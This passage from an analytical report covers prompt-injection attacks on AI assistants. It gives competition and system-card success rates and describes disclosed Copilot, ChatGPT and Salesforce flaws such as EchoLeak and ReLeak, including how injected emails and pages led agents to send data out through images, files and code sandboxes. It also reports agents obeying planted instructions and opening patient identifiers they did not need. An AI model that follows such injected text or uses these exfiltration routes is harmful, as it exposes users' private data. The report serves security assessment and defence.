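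The bound applies to the attacker's circumstances but not their skill. Each rate is an average over everyone who tried that model, including beginners, so an expert could do better than 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The rules also prevented attackers from adjusting their approach over several turns, which a patient attacker might be able to do.

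Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, argues that even a 0.5% success rate is a serious risk because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But only hostile inputs count as attempts, so an agent that reads 1,000 emails, two of them hostile, faces two attempts that day. A particular user's risk therefore depends heavily on how many attackers there are, which a competition cannot measure.

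### How often attacks exposed data

Many of the Arena's scenarios did not involve personal data. In some, the attacker wanted the agent to open a garage door, mark an important email as read, or post a bad review. Others did involve disclosure, such as attaching a financial statement to a calendar invitation or uploading project files to an outside server. Dziemian and colleagues do not sort the scenarios by type of harm or say how many involve disclosure, so the Arena provides no separate success rate for data leaks.

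An earlier Gray Swan competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and covered 22 models in 44 scenarios. Participants could use direct or indirect injection. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

| What the attack achieved | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
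|---|---|---|
| Leak of sensitive or private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Harmful goal that overrode the agent's rules | 7.0% | No figure |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks were almost four times as successful as direct ones at exposing information. But participants chose their own methods and targets, so part of the gap may be due to the scenarios in which they used each method. The information exposures also include leaks to the person using the agent, such as when an assistant showed a user another patient's medical records.

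The 29.8% is not directly comparable with the Arena's rates, which were all far lower, because the two competitions counted differently. Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions, and a session could contain several attempts. Dividing their 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, close to the Arena's overall 3.2%. These similar rates do not show that models stayed equally vulnerable between the two competitions, because the Arena allowed only indirect attacks and generally required them to stay hidden.

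### Repeated attempts

The earlier calculation for 20 hostile emails works for any number n of independent attempts with the same success rate p:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the Arena's lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At the highest rate, 8.5%, the chance would be about 59% in 10 attempts.

The formula overestimates the chance of success when some targets are much harder than others. Suppose attacks work 10% of the time on half of all assistants and never on the other half. The average rate is 5%, so the formula gives a 99% chance of success after 100 attempts. The true chance against an assistant picked at random is about 50%, because repeated attempts never succeed against the second half.

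In the Arena results, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would be expected to break about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 35%. Some of the difference may be because participants spread their attempts unevenly across scenarios.

VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a screen without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, so about a fifth of the attacks still failed. If the attempts had been independent, an attack would almost certainly have succeeded within 200 tries.

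The formula can also give too low an answer, because attackers learn. In the Arena, attacks on several models began to succeed more often after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants kept reusing a strategy that worked. Outside a competition, an attacker who keeps trying risks detection, since each failed message gives the victim or the provider another chance to notice.

### Wording and resemblance to the task

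*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) reported that rephrasing a request to leak a secret raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 0% to 100% with the strongest wordings. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result doesn't show how current products would perform. The secret was a made-up code, and the agent's tools only recorded what it would have sent. The experiment still shows that a score of zero can be misleading when a test uses one fixed set of attacks.

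Rahman and Kim then wrote five new versions of one of the successful attacks. These versions succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five at random would have about a 96% chance of at least one success, compared with 89% for three independent attempts at 52% each. The first figure is higher because the attacker never repeats a wording that failed.

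These odds apply only to someone who already has an attack that works. When the researchers wrote 13 attacks based on new ideas, all 130 attempts failed. No attack succeeded in 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product, as opposed to the model alone, though that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Rahman and Kim do not know what protected the product.

An attack's general strategy seems to matter less than its exact wording. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the Arena attempts into 27 strategies, whose average success rates ranged from 1.6% to 4.3%. The most successful was forged reasoning, which had also worked well for Ye and colleagues.

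Wording may matter partly because it can make an attack resemble the user's task. GPT-4o ignored undisguised requests for the secret but often leaked it when the same transfer looked like a routine step in its work. The banking study found more leaks in tasks that already involved retrieving personal details, which suggests a similar effect. The Arena can't show the size of this effect because its organisers made every harmful action relate to what the agent was already doing.

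### Tests of newer models

Developers often publish a new model with a system card, a report on its results in safety and other tests. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, contains several measurements of prompt injection. Anthropic announced a successor to the model that November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

One of the tests uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, chosen because they worked on many models. The harms include theft of private data, destruction of data, unwanted payments and damage to computer systems, and Anthropic does not give a separate rate for each. Each figure is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

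| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but the conditions may have differed. It tested the other models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. It tested the Claude models without their protections against prompt injection, but with the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests.

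The benchmark replays attacks that people wrote against older models, so it probably underestimates what a determined attacker could do to a new one. Anthropic's other tests let the attacker prepare. In the coding and screen tests, an automated attacker called Shade made 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test used attacks from professional testers, with 10 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' reasoning on and without protections specific to prompt injection.

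| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade attacker | 9.26% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Coding, Shade attacker with more training | 56.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| Operating a screen, Shade attacker | 0.07% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Using a browser, attacks by professional testers | 2.64% | 2.09% | 0.28% |

Practicing against a system seems to help an attacker far more than knowing a few facts about the victim. In the two coding rows, the models and the 40 scenarios were the same, but the second attacker had trained for longer and on a wider range of attacks. It succeeded against Opus 5 91% of the time, compared with under 3% for the first. Both attackers had trained on the test scenarios, an advantage that few real attackers have. In the banking study, knowing the names of the customer and the model made little difference.

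The results for Fable 5.1 include answers from the older Opus 4.8, because one of Anthropic's filters passes possible cybersecurity requests to that model. The filter passed on 95% of the valid requests in the first coding test and about 64% in the second, and all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in the second test led to a successful attack. This result is encouraging, but the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests before they reached Fable 5.1. The combined rate is the relevant one for users, because either model may answer their requests.

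### Capability and resistance

More capable models tended to be slightly more resistant to attacks in the Arena, but with only 13 models this could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues compared the success rate of attacks against each model with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. This accounts for only about 10% of the variation in success rates between models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong relationship or none at all.

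The overall pattern is weak because similarly capable models can differ in how often attacks succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and how its developer trained it matter more than raw capability. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not consistently more resistant, and Zou and colleagues found little connection between capability and resistance in 2025.

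One plausible explanation is that a more capable model may recognise more attacks but is also better at carrying out complicated instructions, including an attacker's. Answering science questions also gives a model no practice in telling a user's request from a stranger's.

Within a family, the more capable models resisted attacks better in the Arena. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. This pattern did not hold consistently in the 2026 tests. Sonnet 5, which comes from a less capable line than Opus 5, was more resistant than Opus 5 in coding and browsing but less resistant when operating a screen.

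How well an attack transfers to other models depends partly on how resistant its original target was. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks, those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the less resistant models, worked on Opus 4.5. One attack template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which assistant a victim uses could therefore develop attacks on a highly resistant model and expect them to work on many others.

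### Why rates from different tests cannot be ranked together

Attack success rates for Opus 5 range from 0.18% to 91% within a single system card. A reader could make either of two developers' models look safer by comparing its lowest rate with the other's highest. A fair ranking needs the same attacks, scenarios, safeguards and definition of success, but the competitions and system cards share few of these.

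An attack success rate can look very different depending on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. In Anthropic's screen test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) and in 2 of 14 scenarios (14%). The rate per attempt is the chance that a single attempt will work, while the rate per scenario is the share of situations with a weakness that a persistent attacker could find. A developer could correctly publish either as the attack success rate.

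Rankings can change even when one team runs both tests. In the Arena competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model by a wide margin. But when Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. These rates are much higher than in the competition because every attack replayed had already worked on at least one model.

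In the replay, only 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, far fewer than on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that improvement is probably real, but the comparison favors Gemini 3 Pro because it had not been in the competition. None of the attacks were written for it, whereas 344 came from successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

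## Have commercial assistants leaked real users' data in this way?

Competitions and laboratory tests show how often attacks work, but mostly on invented people's data. Whether anyone has lost personal data through a product in everyday use is a separate question. The evidence comes mainly from flaws that security companies find in commercial assistants and report to the developers. It has three grades:

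- Demonstrated flaw: researchers made a product send out data from accounts they controlled.
- Known exploitation: someone used the flaw against a person who had not agreed to a test.
- Confirmed harm: an identified person or organisation lost data as a result.

Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants that could leak users' data through prompt injection. For the three best documented cases, EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, either Microsoft or the researchers who found the flaw reported no known exploitation, and the disclosures name no victims. But some of these attacks would have been very hard for a victim to notice, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

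### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for company staff. When an employee asks a question, it searches their mailbox, their Teams chats and the files they can open, and adds what looks relevant to the model's context. Only employees can use it, but the email it reads can come from anyone. It therefore has access to private data and is exposed to text from strangers, which are two of the three conditions for data theft.

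Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found a channel for sending data out, which was the remaining condition. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the flaw, which is listed publicly as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker sent the victim one email, which the victim did not have to open or click on. The attack did require the victim to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. In the team's tests, questions on various topics did this. Ravia does not give a success rate.

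The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, which included the conversation so far, the emails and documents retrieved for the question, and details loaded automatically, such as the names of the user and the company. The context normally holds much less than the employee is allowed to open. A question about a project plan might bring in the plan and some related messages but not a medical certificate in another folder. The attacker did not need to know what the mailbox contained, because the model picked out the most sensitive item in its context.

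Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that the term "prompt injection" is too general to guide defences. He compares it to "buffer overflow", which covers a family of software flaws. Once programmers had a separate name for one type, the stack overflow, they could build a specific protection against it.

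Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the attack got past all of them.

| Safeguard | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Injection detector | Hostile instructions reaching the model |
| Link removal | Links to outside sites appearing in Copilot's answers |
| Browser restrictions | The page loading images from unapproved sites |
| Source references | Copilot using an email without telling the user |

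Aim Labs got past so many safeguards by working on one at a time, using methods that kept working as the team moved on to the next. An early version of the attack needed the victim to click a link, and another needed them to accept an invitation to a website. The final version needed neither. If three safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only 0.1% of attacks (0.1³) would get past all three, but that calculation applies to a single untested email, not to an attack refined in this way.

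According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft began work on it by April and completed the fix in May, and both published details on 11 June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no setting that customers could have used to block the attack before then. More than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024.

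Accounts of Microsoft's position differ. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, while Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft said there was no evidence of exploitation. The second statement is weaker because an attack can go undetected.

Reddy and Gujral also describe EchoLeak as the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a product in real use, but the only known attack was a demonstration by Aim Labs' researchers. Reddy and Gujral's study draws mainly on Aim Labs' account, so it adds little independent confirmation.

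EchoLeak may also have been less new than claimed. Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary that shares the title of Ravia's report, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia answers that those attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a hostile page or severely limited what data could be taken. On that account, EchoLeak used a familiar basic method but was new in how little it required of the victim.

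### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis disclosed another flaw in the same product. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Clicking it opened Copilot's search page and submitted the attacker's instructions as though the user had typed them. Copilot then searched the user's data, and part of what it found leaked through an image in its reply. As with the earlier flaw, several safeguards failed together.

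The instructions appeared where the user's own question normally goes, so a defence that labels only emails and web pages as untrusted could have missed them. The link also used a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that judge links by their domain were unlikely to stop it.

Copilot could search the victim's email, calendar and company files. Taler mentions salary information and acquisition plans as possible losses, but the demonstration took only the subject line of an email. A stolen subject line can still do harm because it may contain a login code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that such codes often stay valid for several minutes.

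Microsoft published its official advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June 2026. By then it had fixed the flaw on its servers, and it reported no evidence of malicious use. It is unclear how long the fix took. OpenCVE's copy of the catalogue entry, *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 30 April, but companies can reserve numbers before they know what they will use them for.

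Varonis had already used the same one-click method in Reprompt, an attack that worked on the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. Taler was surprised that the method still worked on the business version, which was supposed to have stronger protection.

### CoSnitch

CoSnitch, another Varonis finding, affected only Copilot Personal, the consumer product, and not Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to the United Nations University, if a user asked Copilot to summarise a hostile web page, the attacker's instructions could be saved in Copilot's memory. Those instructions could then steer later answers, hide information or make a real security warning look harmless.

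The saved text remained even if the user changed their password, signed out and switched devices, which are the steps people usually take when they suspect that someone has broken into an account. To remove it, the user had to inspect and reset the assistant's memory. Fixing the flaw would block new instructions but would not necessarily remove those already saved.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix on 18 August 2026, about eight months later. That is the longest known repair time among these flaws.

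### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents as a sequel to EchoLeak. The start was the same in each case. An email arrived, the employee left it unopened, and Copilot retrieved it while answering an ordinary question. The data then left by one of three routes:

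- an image in Copilot's answer, which caused Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to pass the data on
- a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that Copilot created, which Microsoft's servers later processed in the background
- Copilot's code interpreter, an isolated environment in which it runs small programs

In *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian trade-press report, Antipov (2026) points out that the Bing route resembles the one in SearchLeak, which required a click. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak by early June and the Bing image flaw in mid-November, so the earlier fix evidently did not close every path through Bing. This fits a pattern in which developers block a particular attack but the assistant can still follow a stranger's instructions.

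In the team's tests, the file route leaked the data after an unusual delay, between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended. This happened even if the employee never opened the file, and closing the chat would not have stopped it.

The code interpreter flaw contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves such environments. An organisation that relied on this guarantee would have underestimated the risk of using Copilot. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

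Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers could automate the search in the same way, which would make such flaws easier to find.

Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the date of each repair. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Depending on when Cato reported each flaw, Microsoft took 28 to 50 days to fix the code interpreter, 83 to 105 days for the generated files and 87 to 109 days for the Bing images. Faisal quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak.

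The table brings the Copilot flaws together. The severity scores run from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | Data in reach | What the user had to do | Reported | Fixed | Severity | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Anything in Copilot's context, including retrieved emails, files and chats | Ask a question that brought up the email | January 2025 | May 2025 | 9.3 | None |
| SearchLeak | Email, calendar and company files the user could open | Click a link | Unknown | By 4 June 2026 | 6.5 (Microsoft) | None |
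| CoSnitch (consumer Copilot) | Stored memory, which the attacker could alter | Ask for a summary of a hostile page | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 8.8 | Unknown |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | Company data the user could open | Ask a question that brought up the email | 29 July–20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 8.6 | None |
| ReLeak, generated files | Same | Same | Same period | 11 November 2026 | Unconfirmed | None |
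| ReLeak, Bing images | Same | Same | Same period | 15 November 2026 | Unconfirmed | None |

### Why the severity scores disagree

The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula the security industry uses to rate flaws. Published scores for SearchLeak conflict. Microsoft gave it 6.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue, gave it 7.5, but The Next Web checked that claim and found 6.5 from both Microsoft and the NVD. OpenCVE's copy of the entry from early June shows that the NVD had received it but not yet analysed it, so the two outlets may have looked at different times.

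Microsoft's entry lists the ingredients of its score, which makes it possible to see where 7.5 would come from. The attack works over a network, is not complex, needs no account of the attacker's own and exposes confidential data without altering anything. For such a flaw, the formula is:

score = 6.42 × 0.56 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U, rounded up to one decimal place

The first term is the impact. U is 0.62 if the attack needs the user to do something, which gives a score of 6.5, and 0.85 if it doesn't, which gives 7.5. The disagreement is therefore only about whether the click counts. Microsoft's 6.5 is the better figure because SearchLeak did need a click.

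The same question may explain why the score for the code interpreter flaw in ReLeak rose, as Antipov reports, from 7.4 to 8.6. For an attack like SearchLeak whose effects also spread beyond the faulty component, CVSS gives 7.4 if user action is required and 8.6 if it isn't. Antipov doesn't give the reason for the revision, so this is only a plausible reading. A change of mind about user action would be understandable, because the victim of a zero-click attack does have to ask the assistant something, but would have done so anyway.

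The word "critical" can refer to either of two severity scales. In CVSS, it applies to scores of 9.0 and above, and 6.5 is "medium". Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale. Reports that call a flaw "critical" but give it a score of 8.6 or 8.8 appear to mix the two scales.

None of these scores measures the harm to a person. CVSS rates loss of confidentiality only as none, low or high, so a stolen sales forecast and a stolen diagnosis can receive the same rating.

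### ChatGPT and Grok

OpenAI's ChatGPT has also been affected. In November 2025, the security company Tenable reported seven flaws and attack techniques in it. Attackers could reach data that included users' stored memory and past conversations. In one of the attacks, the victim only had to ask a question that led ChatGPT to search the web and read a hostile page. OpenAI had fixed some of the problems before Tenable published, but others still affected GPT-5, a recent model at the time. OpenAI has released newer models since then, so these results are weak evidence about ChatGPT today.

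In March 2026 another security company, Check Point, described a hidden way out of the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code, through which messages and uploaded files could have leaked. OpenAI had fixed the flaw in February. Check Point's finding came before the similar code interpreter flaw in ReLeak, and the two together are a reason to test such isolation independently instead of relying on the supplier's description. In August 2026 Adversa, also a security company, reported a finding on Grok, the assistant made by xAI, which is the third developer on the list.

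### Would anyone have noticed?

The lack of known exploitation is only as informative as the chance that someone would have detected an attack. Let p be the probability, before looking at any evidence, that someone exploited a flaw, and d the probability that an exploited flaw would come to light. If nothing comes to light, the probability becomes:

P(exploited, given silence) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

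Suppose the initial probability that an attack has been exploited is 20%. If exploitation would be detected 90% of the time, the absence of reports lowers that probability to about 2%. If it would be detected only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the detectability of each attack matters.

Victims would have seen little sign of these attacks. Reddy and Gujral explain that someone attacked through EchoLeak would have seen what looked like a broken image, in an answer that did not mention the hostile email. SearchLeak was slightly more visible, because Copilot started a search the user had not asked for and the answer might have looked odd, but by then the data had already been sent. With ReLeak's generated files, the data was sent after the conversation.

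An employer's security staff could have seen a little more. SearchLeak left a long and unusual Copilot link that a search of browsing records might find, and Taler recommends looking for such links. In the zero-click attacks, the hostile email would probably still be in the mailbox, but staff would need to know what to search for. Network records would help less because, in several of these attacks, Microsoft's own services carried the data for the last part of its route. The employer's records might therefore show only normal traffic to Microsoft.

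Microsoft was in the best position to notice a leak, because it runs the mail system, the assistant and the services through which the data left. Its assurances therefore deserve more weight than a customer's impression that nothing happened. How much more depends on what Microsoft checked, which Ravia doesn't describe when reporting its assurance about EchoLeak. Such claims can easily change in reporting. In Faisal's article on ReLeak, the subheading reports Microsoft as saying that no customers were affected, while the text reports Cato as saying that it knows of none. Cato can't see inside other companies' Copilot accounts, so its statement is much weaker evidence.

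Official records for SearchLeak are consistent with Microsoft's statement. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824* reproduces an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which lists exploitation as "none" and judges that attackers could not readily automate the attack. The "none" entry means only that CISA had no evidence of attacks, not that it had investigated Copilot's customers and ruled attacks out.

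A successful theft might also be misclassified. Taler warns that SearchLeak could have led to account takeovers, since the data in reach included login codes and password-reset links. If someone used a stolen code to get into a victim's bank account, an investigator would see a valid code and might blame ordinary phishing. The case would count as a prompt injection only if someone traced the code back to the assistant.

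There is better evidence that criminals are trying to steal data this way. Barracuda found phishing emails sent by real attackers rather than researchers, but the emails do not show that an assistant complied or that any data leaked.

A more direct way to find out would be to plant bait, as HD Moore's team did with AI providers. A company could put a fake password in an ordinary mailbox connected to an assistant and watch for anyone using it. Any use of it would prove that the mailbox had leaked, but the company would still have to work out whether the assistant was responsible.

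On present evidence, commercial assistants have leaked data to researchers, but it is unknown whether they have leaked it to criminals on any significant scale. Whether a flaw with no known victim is legally a data breach depends on legal definitions as well as these facts.

### The interests of those who report the flaws

Most of these findings come from companies that sell protection against the danger they describe. Ravia's report on EchoLeak ends by promoting Aim Labs' safeguard, which it presents as a defence for all AI agents. Cato sells AI security services, and Varonis sells software for controlling access to company data. All of them benefit when a flaw appears new, severe and impossible to stop with existing defences.

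Microsoft's response supports the central claims. It fixed all the Copilot flaws, which it would have had little reason to do if the attacks had not worked. Its SearchLeak advisory credits Taler, and the catalogue entry marks the report as "confirmed". The public record for ReLeak was less complete when Cato published, because two of the three catalogue numbers were reserved but had no full entry.

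A fix confirms that a flaw existed, but not how often the attack worked, how many customers were exposed or what a real attacker would have obtained. The companies publish demonstrations, which need only one success, and the accounts of EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak give no success rates. Claims about the scale of the danger therefore rest mostly on what the sellers say, as does Ravia's claim that EchoLeak was the first attack of its kind.

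Microsoft has its own interest in reporting low severity scores and no victims. Because that interest is opposed to the finders', the points on which they agree, such as the existence of the flaws, are more convincing. They also agree that there is no known exploitation. A security company could attract more attention by naming a victim, so not naming one suggests that it hadn't found any.

The number of published flaws does not reliably show which assistant is safest, because researchers concentrate on widely used products and developers differ in what they acknowledge. Customers control neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft 365 Copilot, yet MITRE declined to catalogue Schwartzman's ChatGPT finding, while Microsoft now publishes catalogue entries for Copilot. Some makers of AI browsers did not reply to LayerX. A developer that ignores reports and publishes nothing will have a cleaner record than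 one that discloses flaws, even if its product is no safer.

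## Which kinds of personal data have been shown to leak?

Prompt injection has caused AI assistants to leak every common kind of personal data, but the data was almost always made up by researchers or came from their own accounts. For each kind, the table lists the clearest case of the data reaching somewhere an attacker could read it.

| Kind of data | Strongest evidence | Real or invented data | Laboratory or product |
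|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and contact details | Naik and colleagues: agents emailed employees' social security numbers to an attacker's address | Invented | Laboratory |
| Financial data | Wang and colleagues: ChatGPT Atlas copied bank data to another site in 9 of 15 runs | Invented | Product, on imitation websites |
| Passwords and login codes | LayerX: six browsing products handed over login credentials | Prepared for the test | Product |
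| Private messages | Ravia: Microsoft 365 Copilot sent out data from a context that included emails and chats | Researchers' own accounts | Product |
| Health data | Wang and colleagues: ChatGPT Atlas copied pharmacy data to another site in 9 of 15 runs | Invented | Product, on imitation websites |
| Location and travel | Schwartzman: ChatGPT sent out a full postal code in 2024 | Not stated | Product |
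| Stored memories | Yang and colleagues: ChatGPT sent out a birthday from its memory | Invented | Product |

The evidence on location and travel is the weakest. Schwartzman's demonstration used models from 2024, as did the tests in which Liao and colleagues captured whole requests, such as flight bookings. Wang and colleagues' more recent tests included airline accounts, but only as one of ten kinds of site. *MATRA* (2026), a risk analysis of the agent OpenClaw, describes how one customer's email could expose other customers' booking records. It judges the risk to be very high if nothing isolates the agent from other systems, but does not measure how often this happens. None of these tests gave an assistant a phone's live location.

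Testing with invented data is a limited weakness, because a model usually cannot tell an invented bank balance from a real one and so should treat them alike. However, real mailboxes hold more clutter than test ones, which may make a particular item harder for an attacker to find.

### Health records

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested an application in which an agent writes medical reports about invented patients. The hostile text was in the notes on a hospital visit or in reference records that the agent looked up. In fourteen scenarios, this text was meant to make the agent disclose patient data or hidden information, such as the operator's instructions. Kearns ran each scenario on five small models, for 70 trials in total. The attack succeeded in nine trials, seven of which disclosed patient records.

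The application also kept one conversation running for all its users, so an injection in one person's request could reveal another patient's report. Kearns then redesigned the application so that each agent received only the data its task needed and kept no conversation history. In the same 70 trials, no patient record leaked, though three attacks still disclosed hidden information.

Kearns counted data that appeared in the agent's output, so the seven disclosures do not show that anything reached an outsider. One person scored every trial and sorted the attacks by goal after the results were known. The overall fall from nine disclosures to three could also be due to chance (p = 0.07).

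An agent can open a patient's identifiers without including them in its answer. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, gave five models clinical tasks that did not require names or other identifiers. They planted unique markers in the records of 100 invented patients to detect whether the agent opened the identifiers and whether its answer contained them. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened the identifiers. Under the strictest privacy instructions, GPT-5.5 did not either, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus opened them in 1.3–6.7% of trials. In roughly 48–93% of those cases, the final answer contained none of the markers.

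These rates don't measure prompt injection, because the pressure to open the records came from the user's wording rather than from text planted by an outsider. They do show that a test of only the assistant's answers can miss half or more of the unnecessary access. That access matters because once the identifiers are in the context, an attacker needs only a way to extract them.

*MAFIA* (2026) is unusual in using data from real patients. It attacked an agent that searches MIMIC-III, a research database of de-identified hospital records. The attacker corrupted the store of past examples that the agent consults when answering new questions. In one case, a clinician asked about one patient and the agent returned another patient's prescriptions. For 60 of 103 questions about the first patient, at least three of the four examples the agent retrieved came from the attacker. A checker that examined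 stored examples one at a time flagged none of them. The attack breached confidentiality, although the prescriptions went to a clinician who was not entitled to see them rather than to the attacker.

Reviews can make the evidence on health data look more extensive than it is. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, for example, describes a hypothetical injection that produces a list of patients with HIV.

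### Customer records

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* tested the same models in a simulated customer database and hospital. An automated attacker refined its injections against an agent running on GPT-5.1, and the researchers then replayed successful ones on other agents. In the customer tests, an attack succeeded if the agent exposed data such as contact details, deal terms or internal notes to someone unauthorised. In the hospital tests, it succeeded if the agent collected or exposed patient identifiers that its task did not require. Each model in the table ran in its own developer's agent software.

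| Model | Exposed customer data | Collected or exposed unneeded patient identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-OSS-120B completed only 4% of ordinary customer tasks, so its low customer figure does not show that it is safe. The percentages are consistent with 40 customer cases and 30 patient cases per model. If those were the sample sizes, a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of up to about 9% for customers and 11% for patients. When Opus 4.6 ran in OpenClaw instead, it failed in 10% of the patient cases.

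Three of the models exposed customer data far more often than patient identifiers. The two sets of tests also differed in their tasks and tools, so this does not prove that these models protect health data better. Some of the customer cases involved business secrets rather than personal data.

The best evidence on customer records from a product in everyday use is ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security company Noma found the flaw and told Salesforce in July 2025. It affected organisations that used a feature for collecting enquiries through a web form. The data an attacker could reach included email addresses, sales information and historical records, according to SC Media's *New Salesforce AI agent vulnerability enables data compromise*. Salesforce has fixed the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.4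 out of 10.

An agent can also leak customer data directly to its user. In a simulated phone company in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, an agent running on GPT-5.2 gave a customer's name, email address, phone number and postal address to a user who falsely claimed to be billing staff. In the platform's law-firm tests, injected text redirected confidential correspondence to an outsider in up to 15 of 17 cases (88%).

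### Personnel records and children's data

Naik and colleagues asked for the social security numbers of all employees at once in each attack, so one success could expose the entire staff's numbers. Their three databases ranged from five to 100 rows per table, but size made no consistent difference to how often the attacks worked.

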